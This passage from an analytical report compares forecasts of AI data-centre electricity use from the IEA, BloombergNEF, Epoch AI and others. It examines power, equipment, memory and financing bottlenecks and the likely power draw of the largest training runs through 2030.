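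Many of these projects may never be built or may take longer than their developers hope. Companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest American projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. The median project among the 100 is 8.7 times as large as anything its developer has completed. BloombergNEF finds that development takes 5.3 years for the largest cloud companies and 8.4 years for everyone else. At that pace, a project that a smaller company announced in 2026 would open in about 2034.

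Requests for grid connections are even less reliable. To get the fastest connection, a developer may ask several utilities to serve the same site, and each request looks like new demand. Patricia Taylor of the American Public Power Association told Utility Dive that developers commonly "shop around" one project in neighbouring areas. Operators also request about twice the power they end up using on average. For example, if a developer makes three requests of 1 GW each for a site that will draw 0.5 GW, the requests total six times the actual demand.

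According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed British data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Some grid operators now require projects to show evidence of progress or make a financial commitment to keep their place in the queue for a grid connection. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) surveys these rules, which should remove many speculative and duplicate requests.

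Chip supply is a useful check on the plans, because a data centre without chips uses almost no power. According to Utility Dive, the consultancy London Economics International found that American projections for 2030 would require 90% of the world's chips, which it called "unrealistic". The consultancy was working for an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, but chip supply limits electricity demand regardless of who paid for the analysis.

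BloombergNEF used a forecast of AI chip sales to estimate how much data-centre capacity the chips would need if nothing else limited construction. It estimated additions of 325 GW worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. This is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF's project-based forecast for 2033, even though the chip scenario covers only AI servers. The estimate suggests that American developers will have trouble finding power for all the available chips, whereas London Economics concluded that they would have trouble finding enough chips. Both can be right about the same year only if the utilities' projections are far above BloombergNEF's.

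### Extending trends

The simplest method multiplies today's consumption by the same growth factor every year, so small differences in the rate compound into large differences in the forecast. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Rhodium Group, 2026) projects that data centres will use 10% of American generation in 2030 and 12% in 2035. When Rhodium raised the annual growth rate by 30% for the period to 2030 (for example, from 20% a year to 26%) and by 25% for the period to 2035, the shares rose to 14% and 18%.

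Epoch AI also extrapolated from recent growth to get its figure of about 100 GW for American AI in 2030. This method accounts for bottlenecks that slowed growth in the past, but not for new ones.

### The forecasts in common units

Some forecasters publish consumption in TWh and others publish capacity in GW, so comparing their forecasts requires assuming how much of the capacity is used.

BloombergNEF's numbers suggest that US data centres draw roughly 60% of their capacity on average. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that they now use 5.9% of American electricity, or about 260 TWh. BloombergNEF counted 47 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which would use 412 TWh a year at full power. The table uses 60% to convert every forecast in GW to TWh. At 80%, the top of Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, the converted figures would be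 a third higher.

BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that the world's data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035.

| Forecast | Scope | Year | Published as | TWh a year | Average GW | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, April 2026 | World | 2030 | 950 TWh | 950 | 108 | Chips |
| IEA, November 2026, via Euronews | World | 2030 | about 1,000 TWh | 1,000 | 114 | Chips |
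| IEA, April 2026 | World, AI-focused sites | 2030 | three times 2025 | 465 | 53 | Chips |
| IEA, April 2025 | World | 2035 | 700 to over 1,700 TWh | 700–1,700 | 80–194 | Chips, then scenarios |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | 2035 | 2,354 TWh | 2,354 | 269 | — |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | US | 2030 | 649 TWh (521–843) | 649 | 74 | Chips |
| EPRI, February 2026 | US | 2030 | about 390–800 TWh | 390–800 | 45–91 | Projects |
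| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US | 2030 | 118 GW | 620 | 71 | Projects |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US | 2035 | 194 GW | 1,020 | 116 | Projects |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US, AI only | 2033 | 207 GW | 1,090 | 124 | Chip sales, no other limits |
| Epoch AI | US, AI only | 2030 | 100 GW | 530 | 60 | Trend |

When converted to the same units, BloombergNEF's 118 GW and Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh are almost the same forecast, although one comes from building plans and the other from chip shipments. That is some reason to trust both, but the conversion depends on how heavily data centers are used, since 118 GW would consume 520 TWh a year at half of capacity and 830 TWh at 80%. Other forecasters expect much more. Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026) reports that published estimates of American capacity in 2030 differ by up to about 100 GW, and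 that S&P expects more than 180 GW.

The American and world forecasts are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues estimate that American consumption rose 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh. If it reaches 649 TWh in 2030 while the world total rises from 485 to 1,000 TWh, the United States will account for about 80% of the world's growth. In 2025 the IEA expected the United States and China *together* to account for nearly 80%. Either Smith and colleagues' forecast is too high or the IEA's is too low.

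BloombergNEF projects that data centres will use 2,354 TWh worldwide in 2035, almost 40% more than in the IEA's highest case. It equates this with 7% of world electricity demand, which implies a world total of about 33,600 TWh. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects the world to reach the same total in 2030. If world demand grew as fast as the IEA expects, data centres' share in 2035 would be closer to 6%.

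### Will AI's consumption grow by 25% a year or double?

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use three times as much in 2030, or about 465 TWh. Tripling in five years means growing 25% a year, half the 2025 rate of 50%. That adds an average of 62 TWh a year, not much more than the 52 TWh added in 2025. The IEA therefore expects growth in their electricity use to be closer to linear than exponential.

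*Powering the Digital Economy*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), projects that electricity use by conventional data centres will grow by 40% over the same five years, from 330 to about 460 TWh. The two parts add up to roughly the 950 TWh in the April forecast.

Epoch AI's estimate that AI had 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 leads to a very different number. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach 960 GW at the end of 2030. Running continuously, 960 GW would use 8,400 TWh a year, a quarter of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030. At the usual 60–80% of capacity, the share would be 15–20%.

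The next table starts from 30 GW and 155 TWh and applies three growth rates. Consumption in the last row is at the low end of the 15–20% range because much of the capacity would open during the year.

| Growth a year | AI capacity, end of 2030 | AI consumption in 2030 | Share of world electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (IEA forecast) | 90 GW | 465 TWh | 1.4% |
| 50% (the 2025 rate) | 230 GW | 1,180 TWh | 3.5% |
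| 100% | 960 GW | 4,960 TWh | 15% |

The capacity of the largest AI sites has recently been doubling in less than a year. The IEA tracks these sites with satellite images, and in April 2026 it reported that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. By November it was tracking 93 sites and found that capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news report. But this growth started from a very low base, because big purpose-built AI sites hardly existed a few years ago. Consumption at all AI-focused data centres grew by only half in 2025.

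For AI capacity to keep doubling until the end of 2030, developers would have to open 480 GW in 2030 alone. World investment in data centres was $565 billion in 2025, when AI capacity grew by between 10 and 15 GW. If all that money went to AI, each gigawatt cost roughly $40–55 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the last doubling would cost $19 trillion, more than half of annual US GDP. AI's electricity use would rise by about 2,500 TWh in 2030, while the IEA expects the world's electricity use for all purposes to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year.

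Reaching 960 GW by 2030 would also require chip sales far above what analysts expect. BloombergNEF's chip scenario, which ignores every other constraint, has 325 GW of additions by 2033, about a third of that. Epoch AI's own forecast of 100 GW for the United States also falls far short of annual doubling. If the country has between half and two-thirds of the world's AI capacity, the forecast implies 150–200 GW worldwide, or growth of roughly 40–45% a year.

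The IEA's forecast can hold only if growth slows almost immediately. The agency points to shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and advanced chips, and expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. It also says data centres now cost more than technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so growth depends on investor sentiment.

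Spending hasn't slowed yet. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. In its November outlook, the agency expects total data-centre investment to reach about $4 trillion by 2030. If that sum covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, only about 40% more than data-centre investment in 2025, so spending would have to level off soon after 2026.

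The 2026 figures will be a good test of the IEA's projection that AI-focused sites will use 465 TWh in 2030. If their electricity use grows by another 50% this year, it will reach about 230 TWh, and growth would then have to slow to 19% a year to match the projection.

Smith and colleagues' chip count suggests that AI will use more than 465 TWh in 2030. By their count, AI servers in the United States would use about 405 TWh that year, including cooling. If that is half to two-thirds of the world total, AI would use roughly 600–800 TWh worldwide, which means growth of 31–39% a year. The comparison is loose because the IEA counts AI-focused buildings rather than AI servers, and because Smith and colleagues place too many custom chips in the United States. Still, the most likely outcome is between the first two rows of the table, and 465 TWh looks more like a low estimate than a central one.

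### How past forecasts turned out

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the calculation overstated the internet's consumption about eightfold. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024. Including home and office computers would raise that share, but not close to half.

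The 2010s are another reason to be cautious about forecasts. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only about 6%, while the amount of computing they did grew 6.5-fold. A forecast that assumed electricity use would grow in proportion to computing would have been about six times too high.

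Koomey and Masanet complained in 2021 that researchers were still multiplying fast-growing internet traffic by an old figure for energy per gigabyte, for example in studies of streaming video. But network equipment draws nearly as much power when it is quiet as when it is busy, and during the pandemic some operators carried far more traffic with almost no extra electricity. A forecast that multiplied future AI queries by today's energy per query would fail in the same way, because the energy for a fixed AI task has been falling about tenfold a year. Forecasts that count chips largely avoid the problem, because an accelerator's power rating doesn't depend on how many answers it produces.

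More recent forecasting errors have been underestimates. In April 2025, BloombergNEF forecast that American data centers would have about 78 GW of capacity in 2035. It raised that forecast to 106 GW in December and 194 GW in July 2026, about 2.5 times the original figure (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Even the December forecast was lower than those of Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey, according to *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (Axios, 2025).

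The capacity developers have already built is a better test of whether earlier forecasts were too low than upward revisions, which mostly reflect new announcements. BloombergNEF had expected about 41 GW of American data-center capacity at the end of 2025 and found 47 GW, 16% more. The largest miss was in Texas, which had 8.9 GW instead of the expected 7.4 GW.

Chip-based forecasts have been much steadier. The IEA's figure for 2030 was 945 TWh in April 2025, 950 a year later and about 1,000 in November 2026, and the 17% growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. Kauf attributes the small change between the first two figures to bottlenecks that offset the surge in investment. Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh in the United States in 2028, the middle of the range their laboratory published in 2024. Their estimate for 2024 is at the bottom of the old range for that year. Project lists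 seem to reflect developers' enthusiasm more than electricity use. Chip-based forecasts could still be wrong, and those for 2030 can't be checked yet.

### Why the efficiency gains of the 2010s may not recur

Masanet and colleagues' figures imply that computing in data centres grew by 26% a year between 2010 and 2018, while the energy used per unit of computing fell by 20% a year, so total energy use barely rose. Part of the saving came from better chips, which are still improving. Much of the rest came from eliminating waste that AI data centres mostly don't have.

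Cooling is the clearest case of an efficiency gain that has mostly been made already. Lowering PUE, a site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, from the 2007 average of 2.5 to the 1.145 of American AI facilities cuts the site's electricity use by 54% for the same computing. Lowering it from 1.145 to a perfect 1 would cut use by only 13%, and Smith and colleagues expect AI facilities to reach just 1.136 by 2030.

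Companies also made better use of their servers, often by moving work to the cloud. A typical server in a company data centre in 2014 drew half its maximum power when idle and was busy 10% of the time. Doubling the time it was busy would cut the energy per unit of work by 45%, because the same idle power would be spread over twice as much work.

A similar saving might be possible for AI. If inference servers really are busy only 20% of the time and draw 20% of their rated power when idle, doubling their workload would cut the energy per task by 28%, but each server would draw 44% more power. In the 2010s, businesses responded to better utilisation by buying fewer servers. While accelerators are scarce, AI companies would probably keep all their servers and do more work.

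The largest difference from the 2010s is how fast demand is growing. Demand for computing then grew by only a quarter each year, so a 20% annual fall in the energy needed per unit of computing was enough to keep electricity use flat. The energy needed for a given AI task is now falling far faster than that, but the amount of AI work is growing faster still.

Consumption levels off as it did in the early 2010s in only one of the IEA's 2025 scenarios. In the main case, it reaches roughly 1,200 TWh in 2035. In the High Efficiency Case, people use AI just as much but better software, chips and buildings save more than 15%, and consumption still reaches 970 TWh, twice the 2025 level. It levels off at about 700 TWh in the Headwinds Case, where slower adoption of AI and local bottlenecks also limit the amount of equipment.

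## Can electricity supply grow fast enough?

Electricity supply can probably grow fast enough for AI to keep expanding through 2030, but in the United States much of the new supply will have to come from generators that data centre developers install themselves. Delay is a bigger obstacle than price, because a large gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until after 2030, while electricity is only about a tenth of the yearly cost of an AI data centre. In late 2026, though, the supply of memory chips seems to limit AI's growth more than power does.

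### Four kinds of power shortage

People use "power shortage" for too few power plants, slow grid connections, scarce equipment and local opposition.

A region needs enough power plants to meet demand in its busiest hours and still have a reserve for breakdowns. PJM, which runs the grid between Chicago and New Jersey, uses auctions to pay plants in advance to be available. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, report that the auction for 2027–28 left PJM with a reserve of 14.4%, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of the AI industry. They expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027. They estimate that the United States adds only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all users, while developers will open 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030.

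That demand forecast is unusually high. It implies growth of about 260 GW in five years, more than twice the total capacity that BloombergNEF expects in 2030. The insurer Allianz is less worried about generation. Its *Thinking fast, building slow* finds that planned power plants look sufficient on paper, though data centres may absorb nearly half of the new capacity.

Grid connections are slow because an operator must first simulate how each new plant or data centre would affect power flows at peak demand. If any line would overload, someone has to pay for an upgrade. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. S&P Global puts the queue at six years or more in some important markets. In Texas, data centres totalling 143.5 GW were waiting to connect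 in October 2025, more than the state grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. Developers will probably withdraw most of these projects, since they have withdrawn 72% of American connection requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can delay other projects, because the operator may have to redo studies that assumed the withdrawn project would pay for an upgrade.

The equipment shortage is worst for gas turbines and large transformers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait at three to four years, compared with about 18 months in the past. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the earliest available turbine slots were after 2030. Buyers in a hurry can buy another customer's place in the queue. One place sold for 16% above the original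 price, or 46% with all costs included. Some sellers never had a site for their turbines, so manufacturers' order books overstate how many plants developers will build.

Delays from local opposition have no standard length. Latitude Media cites a count of at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that officials delayed or blocked because residents objected. Some local governments have declared moratoriums on data centres before anyone proposed one. In 2026 the developer QTS cancelled its Digital Gateway project in Virginia. *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) presents the cancellation as evidence that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips.

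Money helps most with equipment. It does much less about a first-come, first-served queue, or about neighbours who don't want a data centre.

### The case that power is the bottleneck

Data centres are built faster than the plants and power lines that serve them. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW site online in 122 days. The most efficient kind of gas plant takes four to six years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues track 40,000 American generators, partly by satellite, and find too few gas plants under construction to add even 10 GW a year in 2026 or 2027. More money can't raise that number much, because plants ordered now will open too late.

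*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA as saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited". Huang has a commercial reason to think so, since customers who are short of power should want the most efficient chips available.

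The research group IFP compares more than 130 GW of possible worldwide growth in AI's power needs by 2030 with 30 GW of forecast growth in American generation. Comparing a global figure with a national one overstates the American shortfall, but the United States hosts a large share of AI computing, so the comparison still suggests a problem.

### Why developers can pay for expensive power

Epoch AI argued the opposite in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* The central argument, given in Ostrovsky's later guide for the institute, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even from expensive sources that can be brought online quickly.

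Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a 1 GW data centre at about $30 billion, with $20 billion for chips and $10 billion for the building. If the chips last five years and the building lasts 15, they cost $4.7 billion a year. Running at full power for a year uses 8.76 TWh, which costs $0.53 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is then a tenth of the $5.2 billion annual total, so doubling its price would raise the total by a tenth. At $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity would make up 16% of the total.

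Recent deals suggest that hardware costs even more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans for data centres that the AI developer Anthropic will use. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Together, these costs come to as much as $45 billion per gigawatt, which would reduce electricity's share to about 8%, even after allowing for cooling.

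AI World reports that electricity made up around 15% of expenses at companies that only run data centres, compared with 1.6% in 2023 at AI companies that own the whole chain.

A private power plant is affordable too. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and that an AI developer could earn this back in 20 days if each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year at a 90% margin. That revenue looks like a best case, because Anthropic's total annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026. But even with a tenth of the revenue, the plant would pay for itself in about 200 days, which is much shorter than the wait for most grid connections.

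AI companies can outbid other buyers, but that doesn't mean supply will grow. If a turbine factory has sold its output until 2030, an AI developer can get a turbine sooner only by taking one from another buyer, often a utility. Other customers may then pay more for electricity. Researchers at HEC Paris estimate that new data centres would raise wholesale prices by 20–40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if nobody built new power plants. A 40% rise would add only about 4% to the data centre's costs in the example above. Households can't absorb the increase as easily, which gives them a reason to oppose further projects.

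### Onsite gas

Data centre developers increasingly install generators "behind the meter", meaning on their side of the utility's meter. Works in Progress reports that xAI's Memphis data centre could at first draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for onsite generators at AI data centres, including 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026 the IEA was much more cautious, expecting 15–27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030. It found from satellite images that only about a fifth of planned American projects had begun clearing land or building.

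An onsite plant needs spare generators because it can't draw power from the grid when a generator fails. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30–70% more capacity than the data centre needs, so 75 GW of generators could serve only 44–58 GW of demand. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for example, has over 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment and its cooling.

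The remaining gap between the two estimates depends on how many orders become working plants. Holbrook and colleagues expect onsite power to run about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of 2026, and to at least double each year for several years. Doubling every year would bring this to 48 GW by the end of 2030, about what current orders could support.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how a project can stall even after its developer has chosen the equipment:

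- In November 2025 the developer applied to build two gas plants. It promised to keep each just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level that triggers a much longer federal review.
- The plans drew more than 7,000 public comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew them and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.
- In August the state's supreme court paused the new permit application. The gas pipeline also missed its deadline that month, without even an approved route.

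Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in spring 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

Running a large site without the grid is also technically difficult. The power use of xAI's chips in Memphis jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out turbine shafts, so the company added 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Labour is another limit, and Holbrook and colleagues' firm estimates that American data-centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027.

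Still, buyers have found alternatives to turbines faster than many experts expected. A year ago, 12 manufacturers had large orders for off-grid data-centre power, and now 22 do. Most of the growth is in piston engines, which utilities seldom want. INNIO, one of the main suppliers, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The IEA made its forecast before many of the latest orders, so 27 GW now looks low as an upper limit. But developers are unlikely to have 75 GW running by 2030, given the permits, pipelines and workers they still need.

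### Solar power and batteries

Solar panels are quicker to build than gas plants, but they supply no power at night. A 1 GW data centre uses 24 GWh a day. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, the data centre would need 4 GW of them, plus batteries that hold about 15 GWh to last from late afternoon until morning. Most grid batteries run for two to four hours, so the site would need roughly four times the storage of a four-hour 1 GW battery, plus more for cloudy days.

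Grid planners credit each source only with the demand it can reliably support in the riskiest hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add over 20 GW of solar and over 20 GW of batteries a year, but both contribute little to their estimate of 15 GW of dependable capacity. The credit shrinks as each technology spreads. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover four-hour shortages, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages, which another four-hour battery does little to reduce.

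A solar site with no grid connection also has a safety problem, because a short circuit there may not trip an ordinary circuit breaker. Breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can produce five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics that connect panels and batteries allow only 1.2 to 2 times. Solar is easier to use alongside the grid. According to Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Google has bought the developer Intersect, which builds large solar and storage projects next to data centres in Texas.

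### Data centres that switch off at peak times

Grids have a lot of unused capacity outside peak hours. Works in Progress reports that 42% of the Texas grid's capacity sat idle for half of 2024. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimates that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users used 0.25% less electricity over the year, cutting back when supplies were tight. Utility Dive reports that a cut of 1% would raise this to 126 GW.

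A 0.25% cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. In the $30 billion example, the lost computing time would be worth about $13 million a year per gigawatt. Some operators already accept longer interruptions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its own AI data centres, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year.

The 76 GW is spare capacity, so using it still takes fuel. New data centres running at nearly full load all year would consume about 660 TWh, or 15% of what large American generators produced in 2025. Existing plants would have to run much more often. Power lines near a particular site may also lack room, even when there is spare capacity nationally. CFR, a think tank, overstated the case when it said roughly 100 GW could be connected without any new supply or delivery infrastructure.

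Utilities have been slow to offer such connections. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* blames planning rules that assume every data centre will draw its maximum power when the grid is most strained. Texas has begun to change this. By May 2026 its regulators had approved two sites that take power directly from existing plants, on condition that the data centres cut their use or switch to backup when the grid operator tells them to. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already do this widely if it were easy. An advisory board to the US energy secretary thinks flexible demand will help but won't replace new power plants, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

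Flexible demand is nevertheless the cheapest large source of capacity. Even if only a quarter of the 76 GW were usable, it would provide 19 GW, more than the dependable capacity added in a year.

### China has power but lacks chips

China, by contrast, added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, compared with 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds in the United States, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. Wind and solar produce much less than their rated capacity on average, but even at 15% of it, China's additions would supply 65 GW, about twice the power capacity of all the world's AI at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma, after touring Chinese AI centres, wrote that people there consider energy a "solved problem".

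Chips are harder for China to get than electricity. The best ones come from TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on equipment from the United States and its allies, and American export controls have restricted sales to China since 2022. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives this as the main reason China stays behind in the group's forecast, despite what it calls a big infrastructure advantage.

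Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for missing ones, so electricity alone doesn't decide who leads in AI.

### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels on a data centre in a suitable orbit would get almost constant sunlight, and no grid operator or neighbour could delay the project. Works in Progress mentions that Google is exploring the idea. The difficulty is the weight of the equipment, including the radiators.

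Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer there can cool itself only by radiating. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates at most 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre. A good radiator panel at 57°C (330 kelvin) radiates about 90% of this from each side, for a total of 1.2 kW per square metre of panel. A 1 GW data centre would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of panels, even if no sunlight fell on them.

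The table gives a rough weight for the whole system. The weights per unit are round-number assumptions for light but not exotic equipment.

| Part | Size for 1 GW | Assumed weight | Total (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels, 30% efficient | 2.5 km² | 10 kg per kW | 10,000 |
| Radiators at 57°C | 0.8 km² | 5 kg per m² | 4,000 |
| Computers | 1 GW | 5 kg per kW | 5,000 |

Launching 19,000 tonnes would take 190 flights of 100 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, a commonly quoted price for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, the launches would cost about $29 billion, nearly as much as Asterisk's estimate for an entire data centre on the ground. If the price fell to $260 per kilogram, launch alone would cost about $5 billion, as much as an onsite gas plant. The panels and radiators would be extra. The saving on electricity would be only about half a billion dollars a year.

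Cheaper rockets could change this calculation in the 2030s. But orbital data centres need the same scarce chips as those on the ground, and technicians can't easily replace chips that fail in orbit. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, doesn't expect GPUs in space this decade, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of his views.

### Memory, money and what runs out first

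Patel expects memory to become a tighter limit than power, although he also co-wrote *US Grid Constraints*, which predicts that the grid will run out of spare capacity. He thinks developers can bypass the grid with their own generators. They have no similar way around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to last at least through 2027. AI's demand for memory also affects other buyers. *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) reports warnings of higher prices for cars, medical devices and telecommunications equipment.

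Some people in the industry think money will run out before electricity does. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP.

Lenders have been willing to finance growth so far, but most of the money depends on support from suppliers. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and that investors have since committed nearly that much in loans. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the TPU systems, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion equipment loan if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected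 part. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. If the cost per gigawatt and the protected share stayed the same, someone would have to guarantee about $600 billion of debt. Finance doesn't limit growth yet, but it could quickly if AI revenues fell short of expectations.

Power shortages haven't stopped the expansion of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chips become only about 40% more efficient each year, so the power needed to run them all must have nearly doubled. Some of those chips may be waiting for a building or a power connection. But Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If power were already the tightest limit everywhere, unused chips would be piling up and their prices would probably be falling.

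*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 listed power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles alongside chips. Memory will most likely limit AI worldwide through 2027, and power will most likely become the tighter limit in the United States around 2028 if chip production catches up before new power plants open. Power may already be the tighter limit for a developer who needs a large grid connection in northern Virginia.

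## How far can AI training runs grow before energy stops them?

On current trends, the largest AI training run will draw between 4 and 16 GW in 2030, up from about 0.1 GW in early 2025. If that growth continued, a single run would need a tenth of American electricity sometime between 2031 and 2033. Growth in power will almost certainly slow by then, if shortages of money or chips haven't slowed it already. Training runs could still use more computation because chips would keep improving, and better algorithms would make up for part of the slowdown.

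### How EPRI and Epoch AI made the forecast

In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the peak power of the largest run, including cooling and other overheads, from three growth rates:

> growth in power = growth in training computation / (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

Better chips do the same work with less power, and a longer run spreads the work over more days. If computation grows fourfold in a year while efficiency grows 1.4-fold and run length 1.26-fold, power grows 2.3-fold. That is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth that EPRI measured between 2018 and 2025.

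| Growth per year | Recent trend | Assumed up to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 times |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Resulting power | 2.2 times | 2.2–2.9 times, most likely 2.6 |

The forecast for power is higher than the trend mainly because EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days. A developer fixes much of its hardware and method at the start of a run, so a competitor that starts later with better hardware and methods can overtake it. EPRI cites a calculation that runs longer than 14–15 months lose out to runs that start later.

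In a simple version of the argument, the value of a day's training grows exponentially, at a rate g per year, the later a developer starts. A run that has to finish by a given date then achieves the most if it lasts 1/g years, so faster progress favours shorter runs. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips by 40% a year, g is ln 4.2, or about 1.4, and the best length is roughly eight months. EPRI's assumptions lead to somewhat shorter runs of about 200 days in 2030.

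EPRI acknowledges that the three growth rates affect each other. A developer that can't make its runs longer might build a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or settle for less computation. More efficient chips might lead to larger runs instead of lower power use. The higher efficiency assumption, 52%, includes a one-time doubling from switching training from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI now thinks most frontier training already uses 8-bit arithmetic, so developers would need to switch to 4-bit for a similar gain.

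PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI extrapolation, based on past supercomputers instead of training runs. It projects that the leading system in June 2030 will draw 9 GW, use 2 million chips and cost $200 billion. Neither forecast accounts for whether anyone could supply the power.

### What the largest data centres show

Developers publish little about their recent training runs, but their data centres are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. That rate is near the bottom of EPRI's range for training runs. In June, Epoch AI had found that the record for computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3 times a year.

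Dividing the annual growth in computing capacity (3.3 times) by the growth in power (2.3 times) implies that computation per watt grew about 1.4 times a year, the same as the long-run trend for AI chips. This is weak confirmation of that trend, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity by multiplying their power by the efficiency of the chips it thinks they contain. The result therefore partly reflects the efficiency Epoch AI assumed. The computing trend is also based on only ten record-holding sites. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to allow for errors, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

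The largest AI data center is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100 chips. The leading site in September 2024 had the equivalent of 100,000.

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected new sites in Iowa and Louisiana to have the computing power of 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100s, respectively, by January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend, although the trend line would be at about 5 million by then.

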